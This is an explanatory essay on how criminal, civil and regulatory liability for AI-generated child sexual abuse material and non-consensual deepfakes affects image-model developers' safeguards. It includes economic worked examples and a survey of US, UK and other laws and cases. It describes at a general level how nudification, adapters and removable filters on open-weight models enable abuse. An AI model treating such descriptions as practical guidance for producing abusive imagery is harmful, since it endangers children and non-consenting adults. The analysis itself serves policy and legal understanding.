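# How Legal Liability for Synthetic Sexual Imagery Shapes Developers' Safeguards

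## The images, the tools and the kinds of legal liability

AI image and video models can generate sexual content, including depictions of children and of real adults who never consented. In the past few years, lawmakers in many countries have extended older offences to cover this synthetic imagery and have created new ones. The obvious defendant is the person who asks for the picture, but legislators, regulators and victims have also targeted the social platform where it appears, the website that hosts the model, and the company that trained the model. Each can make abuse harder at some cost to itself, and one reason to bear that cost is liability, meaning legal responsibility for a harm, which can lead to penalties or orders to pay compensation.

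It is hard to tell how strong a reason liability gives developers to add safeguards. Sometimes a developer changes a product and cites a law. In other cases, the change merely comes after a law, and bad press or a nervous payment company may explain it equally well. Some claims about liability rest only on the theory that a rule should make developers act, and nobody has yet seen a developer act because of it.

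### Adults who must be real, children who need not be

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means real or synthetic intimate pictures of an identifiable adult, made or shared without their consent. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means material depicting the sexual abuse of a child, and the most widely accepted international definition of a child is anyone under eighteen. Under these definitions, CSAM doesn't have to show a real person, as NCII does.

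For NCII, it matters whether the person depicted is real, because the wrong lies in overriding a person's consent and an invented adult has none to override. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) explain in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* that identity therefore helps determine whether an image is NCII at all. If police find an AI-generated nude of a fictional woman on a laptop, for example, the image is not NCII, even where possessing NCII is a crime. Official guidance does not specify how close a likeness has to be, and likeness can be difficult to judge. A generated face may partly reproduce a face from the training data, and software that scores facial similarity does not always agree with human judges. A tattoo or skin mark may also identify someone whose face is out of frame.

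CSAM is never consensual, so consent is not a legal issue, and some legal systems do not require that the image show a real child. British law covers a "pseudo-photograph", an image that "appears to be a photograph" however it was made, and a separate offence covers drawings, cartoons and other non-photographic images. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet lists several harms of AI-made material: it normalises abuse, offenders use it to groom and blackmail children, and the extra volume may make real victims harder to identify. American federal law is narrower, because the Supreme Court treats some wholly synthetic imagery as protected speech.

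In practice, the line between real and invented children is blurry. Offenders train models on photographs of actual abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it, reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) that its analysts often recognise a picture as synthetic only because they already know the victim it depicts.

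### How the images arise

A face swap puts one person's face onto another person's body in an existing picture or clip. Inpainting replaces a selected part of a picture with newly generated content. Style transfer redraws the whole picture in a different style. All three start from an existing picture, usually of the victim. Full generation starts from only a written description and may involve no real person.

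"Nudification" means using an AI tool to turn an ordinary picture of someone into a nude or sexual one. The underlying operations are not harmful in themselves, and some, such as inpainting, are standard in photo-editing software. This makes it hard to ban nudification without also restricting ordinary editing. Services with an innocent purpose may also lack guardrails. Mai and colleagues cite an audit of 155 face-swap services in which 70% complied with requests for nude images.

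A model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, produced by training. Users of a closed model never get that file and can only reach the model through a service the provider controls, where the provider can monitor their requests. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the file, run it on their own machine and modify it, and the developer cannot see what they do with it.

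People often modify a model with an adapter, most commonly a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which is a small add-on file that adjusts a limited part of the model so that it specialises in a subject, a style or a particular person. Making one takes few example images and no unusual hardware, and the file circulates separately from the model it modifies. Researchers have found nearly 35,000 customised models of real people's likenesses on public websites.

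Adapters create a problem for any law that targets a single tool. Mai and colleagues give the example of a general inpainting model and an adapter specialised to one individual, which can generate NCII only when combined. It is unclear which of the two files, if either, such a law would make illegal.

### How much there is

IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos* reports 3,443 AI videos in 2025 that the charity's assessors judged to show photorealistic child sexual abuse, up from 13 in 2024. The count depends on where analysts looked, and doesn't show how many such videos exist or how many people made them. AI videos were only about 5% of the 63,682 criminal videos in the same tally, but 65% of the AI videos fell into the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of the others.

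The number of still images is rising too. Pandey (2026) reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* that the IWF identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025.

For adults, the most quoted number is an estimate of 40.1 million monthly visitors to nudification sites, from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026). The institute listed 181 websites that let a user upload a picture of a real person and get back a sexualised one, then added up the sites' average monthly unique visitors between December 2025 and March 2026. The traffic data are modelled estimates from an analytics firm, which had no data for 21 of the sites. The total can count one person several times if they visit more than one site, and a visitor may leave without making anything. It also leaves out bots on messaging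 apps and everyone who runs a model at home. The figure is therefore a rough measure of interest in the tools and does not count images or victims.

Counts of victims are much smaller and harder to find. According to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026), a British removal service for children received 420 reports from children about sexual images of themselves that they believed were fake in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of the images may not have been made with AI.

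### From training data to social platform

Many parties usually contribute to the making and spread of an abusive image. Someone first compiles a dataset, which affects what a model trained on it can produce. Researchers found that an undressing app from 2019 could not produce images of men because its makers had trained it only on images of women. Large general-purpose datasets scraped from the web have turned out to contain pornography, NCII and, in some cases, known CSAM. A developer trains a base model on such data. If the developer releases the model with open weights, a model-sharing site such as Hugging Face or Civitai hosts it. Modifiers then download it, specialise it and upload the result, and app operators build websites that let anyone use one of these versions. People share the finished images through social platforms and messaging services. With a closed model, most of the intermediate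 parties are absent because the developer also runs the service.

| Party | Part in the chain | An example of where law can act |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset compiler | Gathers the images a model learns from | Offences of possessing or distributing CSAM, if the dataset contains any |
| Developer | Trains the model and chooses how to release it | Civil action for lack of reasonable safeguards (Arkansas) |
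| Model-sharing site | Hosts models and adapters | Offence of supplying a model optimised for CSAM (UK) |
| Modifier | Specialises a model or makes an adapter | Offence of adapting a model for CSAM (UK) |
| App operator | Sells or gives away easy access | Ban on offering nudification (Minnesota) |
| User | Requests, keeps or shares the picture | Offences of creating, possessing or sharing it |
| Social platform | Carries the picture to an audience | Deadline for removal after a report (US federal law) |

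Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, describe developers and model-sharing sites as the bottlenecks of the open-weight chain. These developers and sites are few compared with the modifiers, apps and users downstream, so a rule that changes their conduct could in principle have wide effects.

Other companies support the production and distribution of these images without making or showing them. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) identifies eleven categories of technology in all, including search engines, advertising platforms, app stores, cloud hosts and payment processors. Some of these companies have a great deal of power over the sites that depend on them. In May 2025, the best-known site for sexual deepfakes, with more than 650,000 users, closed after an unnamed service provider withdrew its service.

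American state laws on intimate deepfakes mostly target individuals. Ding and colleagues read 63 of these laws and found only five that explicitly address technology companies or the makers of tools; Minnesota then added its ban in May 2026. They also note that nudification sites advertise their use of AI without specifying which model, and that nobody has yet systematically studied which models and datasets the sites use. Any lawsuit against a developer would run into this gap in knowledge.

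The safeguards available also depend on the link. Training-data filtering removes sexual or illegal images before training, so that the model learns less about them. Post-training safeguards alter the trained parameters to suppress an ability and, ideally, make it hard to restore. Input filters refuse certain requests, output filters check the finished picture before the user sees it, and account controls let a provider identify and suspend people. Takedown removes a picture after it has been shared, often with the help of hash matching, in which software compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal or reported images. Apart from takedown, OpenAI reported using nearly all of these safeguards for DALL-E 2, the closed image model it released in April 2022. An open-weight developer has fewer options, because users who download the model can switch off any filter that came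 with it and have no accounts to suspend. The developer is left mostly with safeguards applied to the data and parameters before release.

### Kinds of liability

Liability comes in three main forms, which differ in who brings the case and what they can get out of it.

In criminal law the state prosecutes, and a conviction can mean prison. Mai and colleagues distinguish five acts that it may cover: creating an image, possessing it, distributing it, providing a tool or service that makes such images, and providing instructions for making them. Few places punish all five. In civil law somebody sues, usually the person harmed, and asks for money or a court order. New York, for example, lets people seek an order that forces a website to delete their intimate images. In Arkansas, the state's attorney general can bring a civil action against the provider of an image generator. Regulatory liability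 arises when a public agency enforces standing duties on a whole class of companies. The US Federal Trade Commission enforces the federal rule that platforms remove reported intimate images within 48 hours, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, enforces the duties in the Online Safety Act. One episode can lead to more than one process, as when two British regulators opened parallel investigations into Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, over its sexualised images.

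Liability also depends on what lawyers call fault, the state of mind or lack of care that a rule requires. This requirement often determines whether a developer is liable.

Intent is the hardest standard for a prosecutor to prove, because the defendant must have meant to bring about the abuse or to build something for that purpose. Developers of general image models rarely have such intent, and the UK government says its new offence on CSAM image generators "will not criminalise AI developers", since it targets offenders who optimise models for abuse. Knowledge is easier to prove because it requires only that the defendant was aware of the relevant facts, whether or not they welcomed them. Tennessee's law on abuse tools uses the word "knowingly", though it applies only to tools designed for abuse.

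Negligence requires neither. A negligent defendant failed to take the care that a reasonable person or company would have taken against a foreseeable harm. The Arkansas law is similar, because the case depends on whether the provider had "reasonable safeguards" in place. Kamachee and colleagues similarly argue that developers who release capable video models without data curation or post-training safeguards "foreseeably contribute" to harm they could have reduced. This is an argument about responsibility, not a court's finding, but a negligence lawyer would want to prove the same foreseeability.

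Under strict liability, a defendant is liable if the harm or forbidden result occurs, even if they took good care to prevent it. Pure examples are rare in this field. Minnesota's ban leans toward strict liability because it prohibits an operator from allowing users to nudify a picture of an identifiable person, and it depends on what the service does, regardless of its owner's intent. But it exempts services that require substantial technical or artistic skill from the user.

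Three further terms describe when companies can be held responsible for what their users do and when they are protected. Secondary liability is responsibility for helping or enabling someone else's offence, and it is the natural theory to use against a developer or sharing site whose users commit the abuse. A safe harbour protects a company as long as it meets stated conditions, such as removing material promptly after a report. Section 230, an American statute from 1996, shields online services from most liability for content that other people supply, but it is unclear whether a picture generated by the service's own model counts as such content.

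## How a liability rule changes what a developer builds

Holding only the people who make abusive images liable often fails online, even though they can prevent the harm simply by not making them. *Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) explains that a wrongdoer may be anonymous, out of the courts' reach or unable to pay. Market pressure does little for the victims either, because a woman whose face appears in a deepfake may never have used the service and so cannot take her business elsewhere. That paper is about platforms, but both points also apply to the developers of image models. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2025) finds in a formal model that when harmful firms cannot pay in full, making the platform liable for the rest gives it more reason to find and block them.

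### What a developer compares

A developer that cares only about money will add a safeguard if it costs less than the liability it saves. Expected liability is the harm multiplied by the chance that a claim reaches the developer and succeeds, so for each possible design:

developer's total cost = cost of safeguards + (harm × chance of a successful claim)

That chance is the product of four smaller ones, because a victim has to find the picture, work out which model made it, bring the developer before a court and win. If each step succeeded half the time, the developer would pay for only about 6% of the harm.

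Even a winning claim may not cover everything the victim suffered. According to an analysis in Lawfare, American developers have a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage property, but their duties are more limited for emotional and reputational harm, which is much of the harm NCII causes. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan argues that courts should extend the duty to emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would.

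### Strict liability, negligence and knowledge

American law mostly reserves strict liability, under which care is no defence, for activities that remain dangerous even when everyone is careful, such as blasting with explosives. Defective products are the other well-known case, but *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that "strict" product liability has drifted toward negligence for design defects, because the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design existed. Someone harmed by an unfiltered image model would most obviously point to a filtered model as that alternative.

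The best-known test of how much care is enough to avoid negligence comes from a shipping accident. In January 1944, the barge *Anna C* broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor after a tug's crew had adjusted the barge's lines. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull, and sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the barge's attendant had left 21 hours before it broke loose.

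In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner of a sunken barge was partly to blame for the loss. He wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner is negligent if it omits a precaution for which B < PL. Hand put no figures into the formula, but he held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours and so had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

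In *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, Feldman and Kim argue that Hand's own test differs somewhat from what economists now call the Hand rule. The modern version takes precautions one at a time and compares the extra cost of each with the extra harm it would prevent.

Under a knowledge rule, a developer's liability depends largely on which facts it has to be aware of. Almost every developer knows that some people abuse image models, but few know about a particular abuser or picture.

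### A worked example

Suppose a company is choosing between three designs for an image model. All the numbers here are invented and in millions of dollars. Design A is an open-weight model trained on unfiltered data. It needs no spending on safeguards and leads to 10 in harm. Design B is also open-weight, but the company filters the training data, which costs 2 and reduces the harm to 4. Design C is closed and filtered, and the company logs what users request. These safeguards cost 3 and reduce the harm to 1. Design C is best for society because its safeguards and harm total 4, compared with 6 for B and 10 for A.

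The table gives the developer's own total under different rules. "Patchy tracing" means victims can trace 10% of the harm from open models and 80% of the harm from closed ones.

| Design | Strict liability, full tracing | Negligence, full tracing | Strict liability, patchy tracing | Knowledge rule, patchy tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: open, unfiltered | 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| B: open, filtered | 6 | 2 | 2.4 | 2 |
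| C: closed, filtered, logged | 4 | 3 | 3.8 | 3 to 3.8 |
| Cheapest for the developer | C | B | A | A |

If victims can trace every image, strict liability makes the developer's costs equal to society's, and the developer chooses C.

The negligence column assumes that B's safeguards count as reasonable care. A developer that builds B then owes nothing for the remaining 4 in harm, and has no reason to spend 1 more on C, even though C would prevent 3 more in harm. A court that applied the modern Hand formula to these figures would require C, but courts may well require less. An essay in Noema argues that American developers are liable only if they omit well-established precautions that would demonstrably have prevented the injury. By that standard, B is reasonable care if filtering is well established and closed release is not.

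When tracing is patchy, the most harmful design, A, is the cheapest under strict liability. It is also the cheapest under negligence, where A costs 1.0, B costs 2 and C costs 3. If tracing for closed models stays at 80%, victims would need to trace a third of the harm from open models before B became cheaper than A under strict liability, and 45% before C became the cheapest. Under negligence, B becomes the cheapest once victims can trace more than 20% of the harm from open models.

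A knowledge rule also favours A. Its developer cannot see what people do with the downloaded file, so it doesn't learn of specific abuses and pays nothing. C's developer pays for its safeguards and may also have to pay for any abuse it finds in its logs. Spier and Van Loo describe a similar problem in early American internet cases, where courts gave weight to whether a platform had edited its users' content, so a platform could use its lack of precautions as a defence. They want courts to consider what a platform is able to prevent. Ramakrishnan worries more generally that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating their models' risks and disclosing what they find.

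These results depend heavily on how much harm victims can trace. Beatriz Botero Arcila, a law professor whose report the Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes, thinks the number of companies involved and the opacity of AI systems make it difficult to identify the cause of an accident. According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, AI harms should be much easier to trace to particular systems and developers than climate damage is to particular emissions. But climate damage is very hard to trace, and it is still difficult to trace a picture made at home with a modified open model and somebody else's adapter.

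Courts could help by changing who has to prove what. Arcila's report, published by Mozilla (2025), recommends fault-based liability as the baseline, with an easier burden of proof for victims and better access to evidence. *Acting with AI* (2026) adds that missing evidence is "not neutral" if the developer controlled the logging. Treating it that way would put pressure on a closed service that kept poor records. The effect on an open-weight developer is less clear, because it never had any records of use to keep.

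### Developers who cannot pay

If only one claim in ten succeeds, a court could in theory make up the difference by awarding ten times the harm, but this works only if the developer can pay. Economists call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay everything it owes. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed how this affects behaviour. Someone with $30,000 in assets will treat an accident that creates $100,000 in liability as if it created only $30,000. They may therefore take too little care, or engage in a risky activity they would avoid if they had to pay for all the damage.

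Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence. Under strict liability, taking care only lowers the chance of having to pay, whereas under negligence it removes the liability. In the worked example with full tracing, suppose the developer can pay at most 3 million in damages, whatever it spends on safeguards. Under strict liability, its costs are then 3 million for A, 5 million for B and 4 million for C, so it chooses A. Under negligence, they are 3, 2 and 3 million, so it chooses B. A developer that could pay only 1.5 million would choose A under both rules. The smallest participants in the open-weight chain, such as hobbyists who publish adapters, may be in this position.

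One remedy is compulsory insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that it has to be compulsory because a judgment-proof company gains little from insuring against losses it would never pay. The paper cites strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect from environmental liability, and evidence that insurance mandates can improve outcomes there. In Shavell's model, a mandate helps only if the insurer can observe how careful the insured party is and set the premium accordingly. Otherwise, full cover removes the remaining reason to take care, and the mandate makes things worse. An insurer might be able to check whether a developer filtered its training data, but would find it harder to judge how well the filter worked.

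Shavell also considers extending liability to someone who has money and some control over the wrongdoer. This is the economic argument for extending it from the user to the app operator, and then to the developer.

### When the model is only a component

A developer whose open model ends up inside a nudification app can argue that it supplied a part and somebody else built the harmful product. American product liability law covers this situation. In a case against the supplier Calsol, the California Courts of Appeal (2015) said a supplier can be liable if the component was itself defective and caused the injury, or if the supplier substantially participated in integrating it into the final product and the integration made that product defective. The law protects other suppliers because, according to a passage in Justia's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule*, sellers of versatile materials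 such as chains, valves and sand cannot become experts in everything that customers might make from them.

A general image model is versatile too, but the comparison with sand may not hold. A victim could argue that a model trained on sexual images without safeguards was defective when it left the developer. Arcila (2025), in *AI Liability Along the Value Chain*, draws on component law to suggest factors courts should consider, including each party's expertise, the stage at which safety measures are most efficient, how foreseeable the use was and how far each party took part in the harmful outcome. For synthetic sexual imagery, these factors point to different parties. Only the developer can filter the data before the base model is trained, but an app operator who advertises nudification takes a much more direct part in the abuse.

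If courts treat open models like sand, A's developer pays nothing, but C's developer isn't protected because it runs the finished service itself. The second route to liability might discourage a developer from helping app makers with safety, since that help could count as participation.

Releasing a model for free may not protect its developer from liability. Choi argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that special treatment for open-source AI rests on a discredited theory that charities are immune from liability. The European Union has gone further than American component law. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), its revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to the makers of defective components and software. MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* suggests that developers might have a defence there too, by arguing that a model's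 harmful output is information, which the EU's top court has treated differently from a defective product.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which holding the upstream AI provider liable can raise or lower total investment in safety. In one case, liability changes only the price, because the provider passes the cost on to its business customers through higher fees. A developer that gives its model away can't pass on the cost this way because it charges no fee.

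### Prison and publicity

Managers can't budget for prison the way a company budgets for damages. Shavell notes that the fear of imprisonment may influence people who have too few assets for damages to deter them, although criminal punishment is costly for society. Suppose that releasing Design A carried a 5% chance of a conviction that the managers would pay 50 million to avoid. Under strict liability with patchy tracing, this would add 2.5 million to A's cost, bringing it to 3.5 million and making B the cheapest design at 2.4 million. But the offence would have to cover careless releases, because one that requires intent would add nothing to the expected cost for a developer that never wanted the abuse.

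Bad publicity can hurt a developer without a lawsuit, and a journalist only has to show that a model can make these pictures, without identifying a victim it harmed. Spier and Van Loo cite a report that X could lose up to $75 million in revenue as advertisers left in 2023 after Elon Musk posted an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Reputation matters less to someone who modifies a model anonymously, and concern for reputation can also discourage safeguards. When Stability AI filtered adult content out of the training data for its image model Stable Diffusion 2.0, users complained, and Kamachee and colleagues infer from later usage that the company went back to training on such content.

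### What the sums leave out

It is uncertain how closely companies follow this arithmetic. According to Spier and Van Loo, there is little evidence on whether product liability makes products safer. One well-known study across many industries found no connection between the amount of litigation and accident rates, and smaller studies of aircraft, cars and vaccines found no clear effect either. But regulation and other things were changing at the same time, so these studies do not show that liability has no effect.

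The model also leaves out revenue and ethics. A closed service can charge its users, and if C earned 4 million more than A, C would be the better choice even with patchy tracing. Some developers would filter out abuse material even if no law required it, and in those cases liability isn't the reason for the safeguard.

Safeguards also burden people who do nothing wrong. Spier and Van Loo warn that excessive liability could lead platforms to block legitimate accounts, and an image filter can similarly block a medical illustration or a classical nude. Consenting adults may want sexual images of themselves or of invented people, and Kamachee and colleagues note that a model needs much the same abilities to make these images as to make abusive ones.

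Suppose that B's safeguards deprive lawful users of 1 million in value and C's deprive them of 5 million. The total cost to society is then 10 million for A, 7 million for B and 9 million for C, so B is now the best design. Under strict liability with full tracing, the developer still chooses C, because it does not bear the loss to lawful users. Under negligence, a court can count that loss as part of the burden of moving from B to C. The burden is then 5 million and the move prevents 3 million in harm, so the developer is not negligent if it stops at B. Ramakrishnan defends negligence partly because it takes more account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to other people.

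## Which synthetic sexual images are illegal, by country

Most countries now punish people who share a sexual deepfake of a real adult or a realistic abuse image of a child. They differ more on whether to punish people who make such an image without sharing it, and on whether an image of an invented child counts as CSAM. These differences matter to developers because a model's safeguards work mainly when it generates an image, while a law that punishes only sharing doesn't apply until someone shares it.

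The CSAM rows below cover photorealistic sexual images of children who do not exist, and the NCII rows cover sexual deepfakes of real adults.

| Image | Place | Making | Possessing | Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSAM | England and Wales | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |
| CSAM | US (federal) | Illegal if obscene | Illegal if obscene, but one appeals court protects possession at home | Illegal if obscene |
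| CSAM | EU minimum | Illegal, but states may exempt private images | Illegal, with the same option | Illegal |
| CSAM | Germany | Illegal if the child appears under 14 | Illegal if the child appears under 14 | Illegal |
| CSAM | South Korea | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |
| CSAM | Australia | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |
| CSAM | Canada | Illegal, with a narrow private exception | Illegal, with the same exception | Illegal |
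| CSAM | Japan | Not CSAM | Not CSAM | Not CSAM, but may be obscene |
| NCII | England and Wales | Illegal | No specific offence | Illegal |
| NCII | US (federal) | No offence | No offence | Illegal |
| NCII | EU minimum | No offence unless published | No offence | Illegal if public and likely to cause serious harm |
| NCII | South Korea | Illegal | Illegal, as is viewing | Illegal |
| NCII | Australia (federal) | No separate offence | No offence | Illegal, with a longer sentence for the maker |

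### Invented children in American law

American law on sexual images of fictional children developed from *New York v. Ferber* (1982), a case about real children. The Supreme Court let states ban sexual images of children even if the images were not legally obscene, because making them harms a child and circulating them adds to the harm. In 1996, Congress extended the federal ban to any image that "is, or appears to be, of a minor", including computer-generated images. The Supreme Court struck down that extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002).

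Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the 1996 law banned speech that "records no crime and creates no victims by its production". He worried that the law could cover a picture in a psychology manual, or films such as *Traffic* that portray minors having sex, according to MTSU's encyclopedia entry *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*.

The Court did not protect every synthetic image. It left alone the ban on altering an innocent photograph of a real child to make it sexual, since a real child's interests are at stake. Obscene images also remained illegal to distribute, because the First Amendment, the constitutional guarantee of free speech, does not cover obscenity. Under the test from *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene only if it meets all three of these conditions:

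- The average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient" interest, roughly a shameful or unhealthy interest in sex.
- It shows sexual conduct, as defined by the applicable law, in a patently offensive way.
- As a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

Mai and colleagues point out that judging whether an image meets these conditions requires context that the image alone doesn't provide. A developer therefore can't build a filter that reliably blocks obscene images and nothing else. The safer design is to block every sexual image of someone who looks underage, including some that American law protects.

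Congress responded to *Ashcroft* with the PROTECT Act of 2003. Its section on obscene images of minors, section 1466A of the federal criminal code, applies to a visual depiction "of any kind", including cartoons and photorealistic images, and does not require that the child exist. According to CounselStack's *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, a man convicted of receiving obscene anime images argued that the law didn't apply because the images showed no real child. A federal appeals court rejected the argument because the First Amendment doesn't protect obscenity, whether the child is real or fictional.

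The PROTECT Act also redefined child pornography to include computer-generated images "indistinguishable from" those of a real minor, and prosecutors don't have to prove that these images are obscene. But defendants can avoid conviction under that definition by proving that nobody used an actual minor to make the image. A House bill would remove this defence, but it had not left committee by July 2026, according to *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences*, which NAAG, the association of state attorneys general, published that August. The Senate has passed a different bill, the ENFORCE Act, which would give section 1466A offences many of the consequences of other child pornography offences, such as sex offender registration. The House had not passed it as of August.

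NAAG counts at least thirty state laws that expressly cover AI-generated CSAM. Alabama and Arkansas require an image to be "virtually indistinguishable" from a real minor, while California requires only that it depict "what appears to be" someone under 18. The First Amendment also applies to states, so a state law that covered wholly invented children without requiring obscenity would be open to challenge under *Ashcroft*.

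### Possession at home

Section 1466A bans production, distribution and possession, and the ban on possession conflicts with an older right to privacy. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish a man merely for keeping obscene films in his own home. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court refused to extend that right to images of real children, because states were trying to protect the victims by destroying the market. Neither case settled whether the right covers obscene images of invented children.

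That question came up in the prosecution of Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin. In October 2023, Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent apparently AI-generated abuse images to a minor. Investigators traced the account to Anderegg. According to the government, he had used the image model Stable Diffusion on his laptop to make hundreds of realistic images of young children. Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with sending them to a minor. They conceded that the images do not depict an actual child. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, and the government appealed.

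The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, upheld the dismissal in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* on 25 August 2026. Judge Lee (2026), writing for the court, expressed "some concerns about the lines these cases draw" but said that only the Supreme Court could redraw them.

According to Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the government argued that *Stanley* did not apply for two reasons: Anderegg's computer and software had crossed state lines, which put the case within Congress's power over commerce, and *Stanley* protected only obscene images of adults. The judges answered that Stanley's films had almost certainly crossed state lines too, and that his right had depended on the privacy of his home rather than on what the films showed.

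The government also argued that offenders could use the images to groom children, that the images make abuse seem normal, that a ban would shrink the market for real CSAM, and that realistic fakes make it harder to prove that a picture shows a real child. The appeals court found that the Supreme Court had already rejected all four arguments in *Ashcroft*.

The ruling is narrow. Anderegg still faces the other charges, so he could be convicted of making an image he had a right to keep. The protection also seems to cover only possession at home. In *United States v. Yener*, a January 2026 Florida case that NAAG describes, the judge followed the trial court's reasoning in *Anderegg* but refused to dismiss a possession charge, because police had found the defendant's phone on him at a diner and other material in a storage unit.

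The ruling probably protects people who run an open-weight model at home more than users of a closed one. A closed service sends the image over the internet, so its user may be guilty of receiving obscenity, as the man with the anime images was. But *Anderegg* did not involve a closed service, and the court did not discuss this difference.

The Supreme Court may eventually revisit the issue. Lee wrote a separate opinion, joined by one of the other two judges, asking the Court to update its guidance. Calvert (2026) made a similar request in November in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*.

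### The free-speech argument and the reply

The argument for protecting wholly fictional images is that the state should punish child abuse and the trade in recordings of it, and an invented image involves neither. Such an image may make some viewers more likely to offend, but so could many books and films, and Kennedy wrote that a mere tendency to encourage crime is not enough to justify a ban. He noted that offenders who might use these images to seduce children could use cartoons or candy instead. He also doubted that virtual images sustain the market for real ones, because few pornographers would risk prison for abusing a child if a computer image would do just as well.

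Critics of *Ashcroft* mainly argue that the technology has changed. In *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, Lyons (2026) argues that the justices in 2002 could not have imagined AI-generated CSAM at scale, and that their reasoning needs to be reconsidered. PACT, a child-protection group, adds in *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* that image models learn from existing images, so their output "is not created in a vacuum". It also says that prosecutors cannot readily tell real images from synthetic ones.

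The point about training is strongest when a model was trained on pictures of actual abuse, as some offenders' models have been. The images it generates depend on a crime against a real child, even if nobody can recognise the child in them. The point is weaker for a model trained only on ordinary photographs of children and lawful pornography of adults, because no abuse went into making its images.

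Evidence that viewing these images leads people to abuse children is inconclusive. After *Ashcroft*, the government could still try to show a "significantly stronger, more direct connection", but the Seventh Circuit found that it had merely repeated its old arguments. The judges looked at some of the research themselves. In a 2021 report by the US Sentencing Commission, 43.9% of people sentenced for possessing child pornography had also engaged in aggravating conduct before or during the offence. This doesn't show that the images caused the conduct, and according to an earlier report by the same body, most research found no such effect when other risk factors were absent.

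Telling real images from fake ones has become much harder since 2002, which is a better reason to reconsider *Ashcroft*. Kennedy rejected this argument on principle, writing that protected speech "does not become unprotected merely because it resembles the latter", meaning unlawful speech. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed in part and would have allowed a ban on images that are virtually indistinguishable from real ones. The PROTECT Act's defence is a compromise that leaves defendants to prove that no real child was involved. But Kennedy had warned that shifting the burden raises serious constitutional difficulties, and someone who merely downloaded an image may not know how it was made.

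Distributing obscene images of invented children would still be a crime even if the Supreme Court kept *Ashcroft*. The dispute is mainly about images that are not obscene and obscene images that people keep at home.

### Deepfakes of adults in American law

The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a US federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without their consent. It covers real images and "digital forgeries" that would look authentic to a reasonable person. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. The Act also makes it a crime to threaten to publish such images, and it requires platforms to remove images that are reported.

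The Act doesn't cover making or possessing an image, so a man who nudifies a photograph of a colleague and shows it to nobody hasn't broken it, though he may have broken a state law. Mai and colleagues find that some states punish making NCII, some punish possessing it, and others punish neither.

According to the Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez, Lee Join House Members and Advocates* (2026), the DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue individuals who knowingly produce or distribute sexual forgeries without consent, who solicit and receive them, or who possess them with intent to distribute. Under the Act, the colleague in the example could sue over the making of the image if she found out.

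According to Terms.Law's *DEFIANCE Act*, a victim could choose a fixed $150,000 in damages, or $250,000 in aggravated cases, instead of proving her actual losses. This would help with emotional and reputational harm, which is hard to put a dollar amount on. She would have ten years to sue, counted from when she reasonably discovers the violation or turns 18, whichever is later, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1837*.

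The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on 13 January 2026, but as of the latest available record it is not yet law. In June, wtfvote.us' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* listed it as "held at the desk" in the House, meaning the House had received it but not sent it to a committee. Because the bill requires knowledge, it seems aimed at people who use image tools rather than at developers of general models.

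### England and Wales

In England, the Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it a crime to make or share an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph of a child, including a photorealistic AI image, whether or not it is obscene. Possession is also a crime, even of images that people make for themselves and keep at home. Anderegg could therefore have faced a possession charge in England for the same files.

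The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 bans possession of non-photographic "prohibited images" of children. The image must be pornographic and grossly offensive, and must either focus on a child's genitals or show one of several listed sexual acts. The maximum sentence is three years, compared with ten for making an indecent pseudo-photograph.

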